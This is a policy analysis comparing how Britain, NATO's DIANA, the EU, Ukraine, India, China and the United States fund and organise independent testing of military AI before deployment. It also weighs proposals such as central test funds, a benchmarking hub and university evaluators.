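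The organisations that hold the money are responsible for assurance, meaning the evidence that a system can be relied on. The ministry divides most of its spending among "top level budget" organisations, such as the Army and the Royal Navy. Each organisation's board must send the ministry's second most senior civil servant a yearly statement of "AI ethical assurance", backed by auditable evidence. Each organisation must also appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer to make sure its projects have suitable assurance.

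The level of approval rises with the risk rating:

| Ethical risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The second permanent secretary or, exceptionally, ministers |
| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation itself, which can delegate the decision |

A project worth a few hundred thousand pounds could therefore reach a minister if it were risky enough. The rating's weakness is that it measures residual risk, the risk that remains if all the safeguards work as intended. A team could give its system a moderate rating by assuming that an operator will catch the errors, before any test has shown that operators do.

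JSP 936 is stricter about updates than the American production rule, which applies only once. After retraining a model, a team must test both its new and old behaviour, in case the model has lost an ability. Teams must also keep three separate sets of data: one to train the model, one for the developers' own tests, and one for a separate team to verify the result. If a system in use starts to behave outside acceptable limits, the ministry must withdraw it until someone at the right level has reviewed it.

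The rules do not require the separate verification team to come from outside the company that built the model. They recommend, but do not require, that large or ethically risky projects have an independent ethics check and that buyers consider access to data and algorithms when they write a contract. If a supplier's evidence falls short, the ministry's own team may have to do the extra work.

JSP 936 does not assign any money to this work. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) record the comment that "Responsible AI is not free" and that budgets need to allow for technical assurance. The boards that sign the yearly statements control budgets, unlike most American test offices, but they also want the systems, so they are not independent in the sense used here.

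### How far Britain has put the rules into practice

The Ministry of Defence describes JSP 936 as "the aiming point or ideal end state". Its *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), published a year after JSP 936, described the work as at "a formative stage". Seventeen organisations had named a senior officer, and over half had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. All of the officers' statements identified the supply of qualified people as the most significant challenge. Organisations also wanted more consistent contract terms.

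According to the same report, the senior officers make sure that someone else has a process for testing, and are not themselves "developers, testers, or certifiers". The report relies on the organisations' own accounts and doesn't state how many systems had an independent test or how many were delayed. This makes it weak evidence about the tests, though it is decent evidence that the ministry has created the posts.

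Outsiders cannot easily check the details either. The second part of JSP 936, which contains the toolkit for rating ethical risk, was not public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a web page for a set of AI ethics cards made with government scientists. The Defence AI Centre has published a handbook for practitioners, which the law firm Burges Salmon describes as an important indication of the evidence the ministry expects from suppliers.

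### Dstl and the QinetiQ contract

Until 2001, Britain had one large government body for defence research and testing. The government then split it into QinetiQ, which was privatised, and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), which remains inside the Ministry of Defence and employs about 4,800 people, according to Dstl's *From bomb‑proof pants to laser weapons*.

Dstl gives the ministry scientific advice from outside the companies that sell to it. It has published a short guide to assuring AI and autonomous systems, and it also runs trials, including one of an Army drone swarm that it delivered with industry partners. But JSP 936 does not require project teams to have Dstl test their systems. Where Dstl has helped to develop a technology, as it often does, someone else would have to assess it independently.

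QinetiQ runs 16 land, sea and air sites for Britain's Ministry of Defence, which owns them, under a contract that dates from 2003 and was originally due to last 25 years. In May 2025 the ministry extended the contract by five years, to 2033, for £1.54 billion (QinetiQ, *LTPA extension worth £1.54 billion to modernise test & evaluation*, 2025), which is about £308 million a year. QinetiQ recorded a further £166 million order for current investment in test facilities.

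A contract of this length gives the ranges a steadier income than yearly budgets would. QinetiQ can hire specialists or buy instruments before a particular project needs them, and both sides have agreed to invest in modernising the sites. DE&S's *£1.5 billion contract with QinetiQ for test and evaluation services*, an announcement from the ministry's purchasing body, also reports a commitment to give small companies better access. But the contract leaves the ministry heavily dependent on one supplier for as long as it runs.

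The contract pays for the capacity to test but doesn't ensure that a project team will use it. The announcements give no price for an individual trial and no figure for work on AI.

QinetiQ is also only partly independent. Through the same contract, it offers drone companies a service called Droneworks, which helps them solve difficult engineering problems and provides specialist assessment (Barton, *QinetiQ launches ‘Droneworks' and plans complex UAS jamming testing*). This is convenient for a small firm, but QinetiQ may end up assessing a drone that it helped to fix. A military test squadron took part in testing one drone at Boscombe Down in July 2025, so the testing involved people who work for neither QinetiQ nor the drone's maker.

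### What the £400 million innovation budget protects

In July 2025 the British government set up UK Defence Innovation with a ring-fenced budget of £400 million a year, ministers told Parliament (UK Parliament, *Defence Reform*, 2025). Ring-fenced means the ministry should not spend the money on anything else. In a later announcement, *A new era for defence innovation*, the government described the amount as "at least" £400 million and promised "seamless pathways from innovation to procurement".

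UK Defence Innovation combines four older innovation units and is part of the National Armaments Director's group, according to WiredGov's *MOD launches UK Defence Innovation and StratCom renamed* (2025). Having innovation and purchasing officials in one group could shorten the transition gap, because those who fund a prototype would work alongside those who might buy it, but it would not make the test independent.

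The ring-fenced money also covers innovation as a whole. Nothing in these announcements reserves a share for testing, so a manager could spend all of it on prototypes. The government planned to put more than £142 million into drones and anti-drone weapons in the first year, but again published no figure for testing. *Same, Same but Different?*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, noted at the launch that it was still unclear how the new body related to some of the other innovation units.

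The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 proposed a separate reform that might eventually matter more for testing, a Defence Research and Evaluation organisation. When asked when it would be established, the defence minister Maria Eagle described a reform still under way, saying that the ministry was changing its whole process from science through to support (Eagle (2025), in *Defence*).

### NATO's test centres

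NATO's innovation accelerator, DIANA, helps companies develop technology with both civilian and military uses. It has a network of more than 200 test centres, mostly existing laboratories and research sites. Universities and research centres apply to join through their national defence ministries, according to NATO's *Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA)* (2025). In Finland, for example, the defence ministry proposes and approves the country's centres.

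The company that wants a test usually pays for it. According to the *DIANA Q&A* (2024) from VTT, Finland's state research centre, test centres charge fees and any company from a NATO country can contact them directly. Companies in DIANA's own program receive €100,000 for the first six months and up to €300,000 more if they reach the second phase, and they can apply for extra money to cover test fees. The member states pay for DIANA itself, in proportion to the size of their economies.

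The extra test money is small. NATO's *IBAN Audit Report on the 2024 Financial Statements* (2025), by the alliance's independent auditors, gives the awards for 2024:

| Type of award | Number of agreements | € million |
|---|---|---|
| First phase | 74 | 7.4 |
| Second phase | 10 | 3.0 |
| Testing, for first-phase companies | Not given | About 1.0 |

The test money averages roughly €13,500 for each of the 74 companies. That might buy some laboratory time, but it would not pay for a realistic trial with soldiers. DIANA chose 150 companies for 2026, according to EDR Magazine's *NATO Defence Innovation Accelerator announces largest-ever cohort of 150 innovators* (2025), so it would need about €2 million to keep the same average.

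The services a company gets depend on the centre. Politehnica Bucharest's *Test Center* offers computing power, its own data sets and a simulator for autonomous driving based on real data. Data that the developer did not collect are useful for finding faults in a model, but in American terms this is developmental testing.

The centres do not belong to the companies they test, but some have ties to them. VTT, for example, coordinates both an accelerator that coaches start-ups and a test centre that can charge them for tests. A centre that depends on fees also has some reason to please its customers.

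DIANA receives the results through the company. Within 30 days of finishing, the company must report to a grant committee on the tests and how it used the money. The committee can demand repayment if the company did not carry out the tests or if the centre does not confirm them. The grant rules that the auditors quote do not require anyone to send the full test data to the armed forces that might buy the product.

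The auditors found that even the financial part of this check was weak. The agreements required proof of payment, but the only evidence was the companies' own invoices to DIANA, for exactly the agreed amounts, with no invoices from test centres. DIANA replied that it had accepted the companies' invoices as long as it also received and accepted a test report, which showed that the tests had taken place. It agreed to the auditors' recommendation for better evidence.

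The auditors reported no misuse and gave the accounts a clean opinion. Their finding is about money, not the quality of the tests, but it matters for independence because DIANA relied on the developer's own paperwork when it could have asked the centre for a receipt.

DIANA can decline to fund a company's next phase, and only 14 of the 72 companies in its 2025 group moved on (DIANA, 2025). DIANA cannot stop a member state from buying or using a product, and each country applies its own rules on testing before fielding.

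### What the European Defence Fund pays for

The European Defence Fund pays a much larger share of the cost of testing than of building a prototype. The regulation that set it up in 2021 provided almost €8 billion until 2027 for research and development projects shared between countries. At its basic rates, the EU pays up to 20 percent of the cost of a system prototype and up to 80 percent of the cost of testing, qualification and certification. Qualification shows that a design meets its requirements, and certification is a national authority's confirmation that the design meets the relevant rules. Some projects earn higher rates, for example by including small companies.

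If the vehicle-recognition module could use these rates, the EU would pay up to $2.4 million of the $12 million for its prototype and up to $4.8 million of the $6 million for its operational test. The army could then pay as little as $1.2 million for the test.

The comparison makes the fund look somewhat better than it is. A single army cannot apply, because projects normally need companies from at least three countries. The companies propose the tests as part of their project, and the regulation does not require a military test agency to run them. The companies also own the results, so a government that wants the underlying data needs to secure access to it.

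The fund does not pay for countries to buy the products it helps develop. It supports a prototype and the tests that follow only if at least two countries intend to buy the product or use the technology. This makes the projects more likely to find a customer than many American prototypes, but it does not guarantee money for production. Each government decides whether to field the product and how much operational testing it needs first.

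In 2023, the European Court of Auditors reviewed the fund's €90 million forerunner, which paid only for research. It found that the programme had produced few results and had limited value as a trial run for higher defence spending. Development projects take years, so it is still early to judge how many products tested with the fund's money will enter service, or how they will perform.

The European Defence Agency, which helps EU governments cooperate on defence, published a white paper called *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* in 2025. It brings together advice on standards, human control, and ways to verify that an AI system works. The paper is guidance, and the agency can't require a country to test a system or stop it from fielding one. The EU's AI Act doesn't require such tests either, because it exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

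### Testing near the front in Ukraine

Ukraine tests many new systems with the units that will use them, often within reach of enemy jamming. Brave1, a government program for defence technology, has given grants to Ukrainian developers since 2023. In July 2025 it opened a scheme called Test in Ukraine to foreign companies. A company sends its product and trains Ukrainian troops online, and the troops test it and report back.

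The company bears much of the cost because it supplies the equipment, but it also gets feedback it could hardly get elsewhere. No test range can fully reproduce an enemy who changes his jamming every few weeks, so a drone that navigates well over Nevada may be lost within minutes near Kharkiv.

The troops do not answer to the developer, but controlled comparisons are hard to run in combat. If a drone with an AI guidance module misses, the cause could be the model, the weather, the pilot or a new jammer. Units might also stop using a bad product without recording why.

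Ukraine also ties purchases to results by giving units points for strikes confirmed on video. Units can spend the points on drones and other equipment through an online market. This rewards products that hit their targets, but it provides little information about those that attack the wrong vehicle, because units earn points for successes. The government has described these schemes in some detail but has not published test results that would show how often front-line trials catch a serious fault.

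### India's framework and China's silence

In October 2024, India published a framework for evaluating whether AI in its armed forces is trustworthy. It gives evaluators a common set of five principles to check: reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. There seems to be no public record of a system passing or failing under it.

India relies on older arrangements to pay for testing military AI. Under its 2020 procurement procedure, an armed service runs field trials of competing products on a "no cost, no commitment" basis, so suppliers provide their equipment at their own expense. This saves the service money and leaves it in charge of the test, but it favours large companies that can afford to lend equipment for months. A separate 2020 scheme offers grants covering up to 75 percent of the cost of new test facilities, with companies and state governments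 paying the rest.

Very little about China's testing of military AI is public. New regulations on testing military equipment took effect in February 2022, and state media described a sequence that runs from performance trials through operational trials to checks in service. A 2021 Chinese position paper for a UN meeting called for human control of weapons that use AI. Neither shows how testers treat a retrained model. The published defence budget has only three categories (personnel, training and maintenance, and equipment), so outsiders cannot tell what China spends on tests.

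### Who chooses, pays, sees the data and can delay?

The table applies the four parts of independence to each arrangement, with the American rules for major programs in the first row.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the tester | Who pays | Who sees the data | Who can delay fielding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, major programs | The service, under a plan the operational test office approves | The program | The operational test office, which reports to Congress | Department leaders; by law, full production must wait for the test |
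| United Kingdom | The project team, within JSP 936 | The project's organisation; the ministry pays QinetiQ to run ranges | Those responsible for the risk, as far as contracts allow | Senior officials or ministers, depending on risk |
| NATO's DIANA | Usually the company | The company, sometimes with a DIANA grant | The company and the centre; DIANA gets a report | Each member state |
| European Defence Fund | The companies in the project | The EU, governments and companies | The companies; governments by agreement | Each member state |
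| Ukraine's front-line trials | Brave1 and military units | Companies and the state | The units, Brave1 and the company | The defence ministry and commanders |
| India's field trials | The service | The supplier provides equipment; the service runs the trial | The service | The service and the defence ministry |
| China | Military authorities; details not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |

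For a small AI project, the most important difference between British and American rules is probably that Britain's apply according to risk instead of cost. They cover systems that fall below the American cost thresholds and make a named official accountable for them. However, the official who can delay a system is usually part of the chain of command that wants it, and depends on evidence from the project team.

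The European cost-sharing rates make a test cheap for the government that needs it. They could be combined with a risk rating, since the rating can create a duty to test and the subsidy can help pay for it. The tester would still not be independent unless someone outside the project chose who ran the test.

American testing has more failures on record, but that doesn't mean it is worse. Congress requires the operational test office to report on programs by name, and auditors have followed individual weapons for decades. The British officers' report and the Indian framework contain no comparable list of systems that failed. Britain and India may have had fewer failures, run fewer tests or just published less, and the public evidence doesn't show which.

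## What arrangements have been proposed to fund testing before deployment?

American advisory boards, lawmakers and researchers have proposed at least six ways to fund or organise tests of military AI before deployment. Two other designs, a protected share of each program's budget and a central test fund, would address the funding problem more directly, but no official body seems to have proposed either in detail. Most of the eight would make tests easier to pay for, but few would let the tester block the deployment of a system that fails.

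### A protected share of each program's budget

Congress could require every program to reserve part of its research money for independent tests. Program offices could then no longer cover development overruns by cutting those tests. In the earlier example, a manager with $20 million a year could absorb a budget cut by dropping two retests. If the law protected 18 percent of that budget, or $3.6 million, for testing, the manager would have to find the savings elsewhere.

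A fixed percentage suits steady retesting better than one large test. If the same program reserved 10 percent, it would set aside $2 million a year. Because a program has two years to commit research money, its reserve would never exceed $4 million. That would not cover the $6 million operational test of the vehicle-recognition module unless the office could pay for it in stages. To pay for the test all at once, the program would have to reserve at least 15 percent.

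A percentage also doesn't reflect risk. A cheap model that ranks targets may need far more testing than an expensive one that schedules repairs, so Congress might do better to base the share on risk, as Britain does with its approvals.

The biggest weakness of a rule that reserves test money from program budgets is that a new prototype has no program budget. The rule would also have to cover prototype awards, where testing would take a large share of the money. The module's prototype cost $12 million and its test would add $6 million, a third of the combined total. If every prototype needed such a test, an innovation unit with a fixed budget could fund only two-thirds as many. The unit could reasonably object that many prototypes fail early and never need an operational test, though it could recover the money reserved for those.

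The program office would probably still choose the tester. It could also count the contractor's own tests towards the share unless Congress defined which tests qualified.

### A central fund outside the program offices

Under a central fund, Congress would give test money to an office that does not buy the systems, such as the operational test office or the Test Resource Management Center. That office would decide which systems to test and pay the service test agencies to run the tests. A small project with no budget of its own could apply, and a program's overrun would not reduce the money for its test.

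The module's operational test and a year of retests would cost $9.6 million, so a $100 million fund of this kind would cover ten similar systems in the first year. That $100 million is about 0.05 percent of the research account, but nearly as much as the department requested for the whole operational test office in fiscal 2027.

Retests would soon use up most of the money, however. With $100 million a year, each system costing the same as the module and nothing leaving service, the fund would develop like this:

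| Year | Retests of earlier systems, $ million | New systems it could test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 36.0 | 6 |
| 3 | 57.6 | 4 |
| 4 | 72.0 | 2 |

The fund's managers could avoid this by returning responsibility for retests to the programs after a year or by paying for simulators that make retests cheaper.

A central fund would also give program managers a reason to leave tests out of their own budgets and let the fund pay. To prevent this, Congress could require each program to contribute, much as European governments pay part of the cost of tests that the European Defence Fund supports. A central fund is also easy to cut, because no weapon depends on it and no company builds anything with it. The proposal to cut the operational test office's account by two-thirds illustrates this risk.

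### The Defense Innovation Board's "Oasis" funds

In July 2023, the Defense Innovation Board proposed an "Oasis" fund to help companies cross the "valley of death" between small research projects and regular programs, according to C4ISRNET's *Defense Innovation Board pushes Oasis fund for promising technology* (2023). The board repeated the idea in more detail in January 2025, which suggests that the Defense Department had not adopted it.

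The 2025 version would give each service a permanent Oasis Fund. According to the board, the services free up more than $15 billion in the last 48 hours of every fiscal year, when they no longer need to hold it for emergencies. Each service could move a fixed amount of this into a transition account, where it would remain available after the fiscal year ends, and spend it on research, purchases or upkeep. The service's head of acquisition would choose which products to support.

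The board argues that this would cost taxpayers nothing extra because Congress has already appropriated the money, but that is true only of money a service would otherwise have spent in a hurry. Using money that would have expired unspent adds to federal spending. Appropriators may also dislike an account that lets a service keep money past its deadline and spend it on something other than its original purpose, given how they reacted to the much smaller software pilot.

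The board proposed limits on the size and duration of the awards, and yearly reports to Congress, but it did not make awards conditional on testing. A service could therefore use its Oasis Fund to take a drone straight from a successful demonstration into production. The fund would provide the missing production money without addressing the gap in testing.

Adding such a condition would be fairly simple. The head of acquisition could release enough money for an operational test and hold back the production money until independent evaluators had reported. This design would probably give test results more influence over a small program than the others would, because the company and the program office would both need the evaluation to receive the production money. But the head of acquisition, whose job is to buy equipment, would still make the final decision.

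Congress created an older bridge fund, the Rapid Innovation Fund, in the defence authorization act for fiscal 2011. By the board's account, it distributed more than $2.2 billion over nine years, in awards averaging $2.5 million. About 57 percent of the projects moved on to the next stage of funding or expected to, and troops used the products of at least 31 percent. Congress nonetheless removed the fund's money in fiscal 2020, and its successor was still unfunded when the board wrote. These figures show that bridge money can get products into service, but they don't cover whether anyone independent tested the products first.

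A newer program, Accelerate the Procurement and Fielding of Innovative Technologies (APFIT), fills part of the gap. It awards $10 million to $50 million for mature products that lack the money for fielding, according to OODA Loop's *The Latest DoD Accelerate the Procurement and Fielding of Innovative Technologies*. In fiscal 2023, 11 program offices received money to buy such products. The $6 million test would have exceeded the average award from the old fund but fallen below APFIT's range, and APFIT pays for purchases rather than tests.

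### Shared facilities and House section 213

Sharing facilities would make tests cheaper or easier to arrange, but someone would still have to pay for them. Section 213 of the House Armed Services Committee's May 2026 proposals would require the Test Resource Management Center to build an online directory of every test facility in the United States that the department could use. It would cover sites owned by universities, companies, states and the National Guard as well as the main military ranges. Each entry would describe the equipment and give a contact for booking. The Center would have to set up the directory within 180 days and update it at least once a year.

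The same section would allow but not require the Center to set up regional test hubs inside or outside the United States. When choosing locations, the Center would have to consider whether the region helps testers simulate realistic threats and weather. The text provides no money for the directory or the hubs. The provision became section 215 in the version that came out of committee, according to the list of contents on Bill Sponsor, a site that republishes legislation.

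A directory could save a small program months of phone calls. It would not make testing more independent, because the "qualified partners" who could use it include contractors developing products for the department. A drone company, for example, could use it to find a good range, test its own drone there and bring the results to a buyer.

The main obstacle to better facilities is money. The Defense Science Board's *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024) found a backlog of about $6.5 billion in unfunded construction projects for research and testing. Money for buildings comes from yet another budget account, military construction, in which test ranges compete with barracks, hangars and runways. The major ranges had recently received slightly more than $100 million a year from it. The board calculated that clearing the backlog at $100 million a year would take 65 years. It recommended looking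 for ways to raise the priority of test construction, and relying more on digital tools in the meantime.

The board's best example of a shared tool is the Joint Simulation Environment, in which pilots fly virtual F-35s against simulated enemies. The F-35 program office paid for most of it, but the government owns the design and built it so that other aircraft programs could use it. The F-22 and F-18 were already being added. Testers checked the simulator by flying missions in real F-35s and then repeating the missions in the simulator. The Air Force's operational test centre had accredited it for use in the F-35's operational test.

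The F-35 program shows that a single program can pay for a tool that others then share, but it is among the largest weapon programs in history. A $12 million AI project could not do the same. For small projects, the Center or a portfolio executive would have to buy the $8 million simulator from the worked example and then let programs use it.

Congress can also use funding to push for common designs. A section of the Senate's fiscal 2027 defence bill, listed on Bill Sponsor, would limit spending on some of the Center's portable test instruments until the department reports on a common architecture for instruments used with unmanned vessels.

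### A $10 million benchmarking hub

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, used to compare different models or versions of one model. *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, a Federation of American Scientists memo by a policy fellow, proposes a benchmarking hub led by the Chief Digital and AI Office. The Defense Innovation Unit and a council of chief AI officers from across the government would help run it.

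The hub would work in four steps:

1. It would write military benchmarks, such as identifying objects in satellite images or following the rules of engagement in a particular region, and keep them in a shared store.
2. Suppliers would have to put their models through the benchmarks before the department awarded a contract.
3. A team inside the Chief Digital and AI Office would attack the models to find weaknesses.
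4. The department would repeat the benchmarks after deployment, in case performance had declined.

The memo proposes adding $10 million to an existing $10 million budget for testing and research. Part of the increase could come from $500 million already allocated for AI at the combatant commands, which direct US forces in each region. If that proved impossible, the department could ask Congress for the money.

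A budget of $20 million is small for the job. It would come to about $53,000 for each of the 378 AI uses that GAO counted in February 2026. The memo puts the cost of benchmarking an advanced model in the millions, but its example is GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, so the estimate is too old to plan a budget around. The hub could still be good value for retesting, because it could run the same tasks on every new version without paying for another field test.

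However, *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026), a review of evaluation methods for AI in general, points out that the fixed tasks in benchmarks do not capture how people use a system or how an enemy might deceive it. Models can also score well because the test questions were in their training data. The hub would therefore have to keep some of its questions secret from suppliers, which the department can do more easily than most buyers because it has classified data.

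The choice of host is another weakness. The Chief Digital and AI Office already has to deliver new models within 30 days, so a hub there would be independent of suppliers but not of the people trying to get models into use. The memo's proposal to replace supplier-led tests with tests that the department designs and runs would still be a real improvement. The operational test office might be a more independent host, if it had the staff.

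### A senior official for AI testing

The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) examined AI testing in the Air Force and Space Force. It found that nobody below the Secretary of the Air Force and the two service chiefs had the authority to make the changes AI testing needed. It recommended appointing a general or senior civilian as an AI testing "champion", who would report to the Secretary and make sure programs planned and paid for tests from the start.

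The Air Force already had a chief of AI test and operations, an officer who also commanded the 96th Operations Group. The committee considered the post a good step but thought it lacked the authority to change the whole service. The committee also advised against giving the job to the service's chief data and AI officer, because testing needs its own expertise.

A National Academies committee described earlier testing as "notoriously under-resourced" and called for much greater investment in AI testing, starting with an updated analysis of what the Air Force needed. It did not estimate the cost, but it wanted future budgets to sustain the funding, since a new post that was well funded for only one year would achieve little.

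The committee's precedent was an earlier National Academies study that had recommended one senior leader for Air Force experiments. The Air Force chose General Ellen Pawlikowski, who set up a planning group that was still working years later. This shows that the service can act on such advice, but it is weaker evidence that a champion would improve testing, because the committee was judging the success of its own institution's advice and gave few measured results. There seems to be no public record that the Air Force appointed an AI testing champion with the powers the committee wanted.

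Kane and Chaudhry made a similar proposal for the whole department in August 2026. They would treat staff, computing power, data and evaluation together as one of the department's priority AI projects, under a single leader from the Responsible AI Office. That status would give the project monthly attention from the under secretary for research and engineering and direct access to the Barrier Removal Board. Its leader would need budget authority, and the department would measure progress by results such as engineers hired and contracts signed with adequate data rights.

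The leader would have two years to move existing money towards these needs. If that did not work, the Secretary would ask Congress for dedicated funding. This plan could start without a new law, but two years is a long time when suppliers replace their models every few months. Kane and Chaudhry acknowledge that the leader would come from an office that has lost many of its staff, but argue that the higher status would help it get resources.

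A more radical change would merge the Pentagon's test oversight offices. Congress asked the Defense Science Board to consider this. One option was a single director of testing who would report to the Secretary and oversee both developmental and operational tests. The board advised against a merger because none of the reorganisations it examined seemed likely to make testing faster, and the existing structure protected the independence of operational testing. The board finished its report nine months before Hegseth cut the operational test office, so the structure it recommended keeping included an office about twice the present size.

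### The power to certify budgets

An official who can certify budgets does not need a large budget of their own. The Test Resource Management Center already certifies the services' planned spending on ranges and other shared test resources, but not their spending on each program's tests.

Section 211 of the House committee's proposals would give the under secretary for research and engineering a similar power over research budgets, with a deadline of January 31. If the under secretary refused to certify a budget, the Secretary would have to tell Congress how the department planned to respond within 15 days of the President's budget request.

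The power would cover only budget activities 6.1 to 6.3. It would exclude 6.4, where prototyping of particular systems begins, and the later activities that pay for operational tests. In fiscal 2026, it would have covered about $28 billion of research spending and excluded more than $160 billion. These exclusions limit the power's use for testing, but they are deliberate, because the House committee wrote the section to protect science spending.

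Congress could extend the same power to later activities and give it to the operational test office, DOT&E. No named advocate seems to have proposed this, but the office already does some of the work. DOT&E explains that its annual report must comment on the money available for operational and live-fire tests. Senate appropriators also asked it to assess whether the services were funding the facilities, equipment and people needed for agreed tests of programs on its oversight list, and DOT&E's fiscal 2024 report lists that assessment as complete. A formal certificate would turn these comments into a decision that the Secretary had to respond to.

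The reviewers would need the R-3 cost sheets and enough analysts to read them. They would also need to see the budgets in the autumn, because a warning at the end of January would probably lead to a letter to Congress instead of a change in the budget.

### University and non-profit evaluators

Kane and Chaudhry want Congress to pay for independent testing at universities and federally funded research centres, the non-profit organisations that do technical work for the government. They suggest building on MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which already carry out classified evaluations.

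These centres would compare a model's accuracy with that of human analysts, using classified data from real operations. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps has already done this with Maven. As of 2024, its evaluations found that Maven identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time and human analysts 84 percent of the time. Those results are more than two years old and may not reflect Maven's current performance, but they show that the military can run this kind of test and get a result a commander can understand.

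The centres would also attack the models, measure how carefully operators check a model's suggestions under time pressure, and repeat the tests on each new version. Part of the work would take place outside the Pentagon, and the results would go into required reports. Kane and Chaudhry do not give a cost, and they admit that the methods barely exist.

The fiscal 2026 defence act directs the department to set up an AI institute at a university, but for research and training, not regular evaluations. The act also provides for a testing "sandbox" (a separate environment for trying out models), the model assessment team and a committee to oversee AI. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the department had set up none of these three by August 2026, although all the deadlines had passed. A new law to fund outside testers could also go unimplemented unless Congress gives the money directly to the centres.

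Outside evaluators can also lack independence. The Institute for Defense Analyses lost its work for the operational test office within weeks of Hegseth's memorandum, because the department controlled the contracts. A centre that depends on one sponsor may hesitate to publish a finding the sponsor dislikes. Some research centres also help develop military technology and should not evaluate their own work. Ho and colleagues identify independence and resources as the two central problems in designing public evaluation of AI, and this proposal would need to solve both.

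### What would happen to the $6 million test?

Under the existing rules, nobody could pay for the module's operational test until March 2029. The table assumes that each design was already law and funded by the field trial in April 2027. This assumption is generous, since most of the designs are still proposals.

| Design | Effect on the $6 million | Earliest operational test |
|---|---|---|
| Protected share | The innovation unit has reserved it, if the rule covers prototype awards | Summer 2027 |
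| Central fund | The fund pays all or most of it | Summer 2027 |
| Oasis Fund | The Army moves leftover money into the fund at the end of September 2027 | October 2027 |
| Regional hub | The hub lends instruments and saves up to $1.2 million | March 2029 |
| Benchmarking hub | The hub checks the model, but does not pay for the field test | March 2029 |
| Senior official | The official pays, if the post has its own test budget | Summer 2027 |
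| Budget certification | A reviewer could warn in January 2028 that the test is missing | March 2029 |
| Outside evaluators | Congress covers at least the $1.3 million for evaluators | Depends on who pays the other $4.7 million |

The arrangements that could allow earlier testing all set money aside before anyone knows which prototype will succeed. The fund does not need to be particularly large, but Congress has to approve money for tests it cannot yet identify. Persuading Congress to do this is probably the hardest part, because appropriators normally want to know what they are paying for.

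The designs that leave the date at March 2029 could still improve the test. If the benchmarking hub found in the summer of 2027 that the module confused tanks with tractors, the supplier would have well over a year to fix the problem. The Army might also decide not to spend $6 million on a module that was clearly not ready.

### Who would choose the tester and pay for retests?

The next table compares the designs on the four parts of independence and adds retesting.

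| Design | Who chooses the tester | Who pays | Who sees the data | Who can delay fielding | Retests after updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected share | Program office, unless Congress decides otherwise | The program | Whoever the contract allows | No change | Yes, if the share is large enough |
| Central fund | The fund's managers | The fund | The tester, if access is a condition of the money | No change | Yes, but they use up money for new tests |
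| Oasis Fund with a test condition | The service's head of acquisition | The service | The tester and the head of acquisition | The head of acquisition, by withholding production money | Not in the proposal |
| Directory and regional hubs | Whoever books the facility | The user | The user | No change | Easier to book, but not funded |
| Benchmarking hub | Chief Digital and AI Office | The same office | The hub and those with access to its store | Buying officials, by refusing a contract | Yes, by repeating the benchmarks |
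| Senior official | The official, within the service | The service | Testers, under rules the official sets | Depends on the powers of the post | Yes, if future budgets allow |
| Budget certification | No change | The program | No change | No change | Only if the review covers them |
| Outside evaluators | Congress or a sponsoring office | Congress | The evaluators, with reports on the results | Nobody outside the department | Yes, for every new version |

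A central fund that used outside evaluators would score best on the first three parts of independence, but neither the fund nor the evaluators would add the power to delay fielding. An Oasis Fund with a test condition would help provide that power. Kane and Chaudhry come closest to proposing it for commercial models. They want a test of what a model can do, separate from its security approval, and they want the department to be unable to relax that test however fast the security process becomes. They do not say who would enforce the test if a commander or the Secretary wanted the model anyway.

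How to pay for retests depends on how often a system changes. The Defense Science Board gives three examples. Software that recognises major combat vehicles may need few updates, so testers can check each one by hand. A system for jamming roadside bombs may need a new version within days or hours, so most of the testing would have to be automated, with a tester reviewing the results. Electronic warfare software that adapts during a battle leaves no time for a human to check it, so testers would have to examine its limits beforehand, and the software should warn operators when conditions differ from those it was trained on.

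Payments for individual tests work well for the vehicle software, if it changes as rarely as the board expects. Most of the cost of testing the jammer comes before its first update, when someone has to build the automated tests. A central fund that accepted only applications for single tests would not cover that work. The board also recommended a yearly assessment of the department's capacity to test AI, which would help a fund's managers decide when to buy tools instead of paying for individual tests.

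### Delay, duplication, suppliers and unspent money

The most common objection is that more testing means more delay. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) lists testing and evaluation requirements among eight bottlenecks that slow the military's use of AI. In the Air & Space Forces Magazine article, Shanahan, the Pentagon's former AI chief, doubted that every update should return to a central test facility "in the heat of war."

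Shanahan is probably right about urgent updates in wartime, where automated tests are better than a queue for a central range. The objection is weaker for a new system in peacetime. In the worked example, a central fund would bring the test forward by well over a year. Early tests can also save time, since design changes cost more the later they come (CNAS 2025). Security approval can also take longer than a test. Kane and Chaudhry cite a mid-2026 survey in which none of the department's decision-makers reported an approval in under six months. They propose making provisional security approval the normal route for models that change quickly, which would leave more time to check whether the models work.

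Duplication is a more serious risk than supporters of these designs tend to admit. The benchmarking hub, the assessment team that Congress ordered, the service test agencies and outside research centres could each write their own tests for the same model. A supplier might then face four sets of tests, and buyers could choose the result they liked. Some overlap is useful, though, because two testers who work separately may find different faults. The Defense Science Board did not regard separate oversight of developmental and operational testing as a real disadvantage. Shared data and a common record of results would remove most of the waste without putting every tester in one office.

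Suppliers could also gain too much control over the tests. They know their models best, they would take part in the benchmarks, and they could offer to run the tests more cheaply than the government. Contract terms can give them control before testing begins. Ho and colleagues describe a law school that almost signed a licence for an AI product that barred it from any "test or review". The school had the restriction removed after last-minute negotiations. A military buyer should have more bargaining power than a law school, but it can use that power only if someone reads the terms before the contract is signed. Secret test questions and evaluators who are not paid by the supplier would also help limit suppliers' control.

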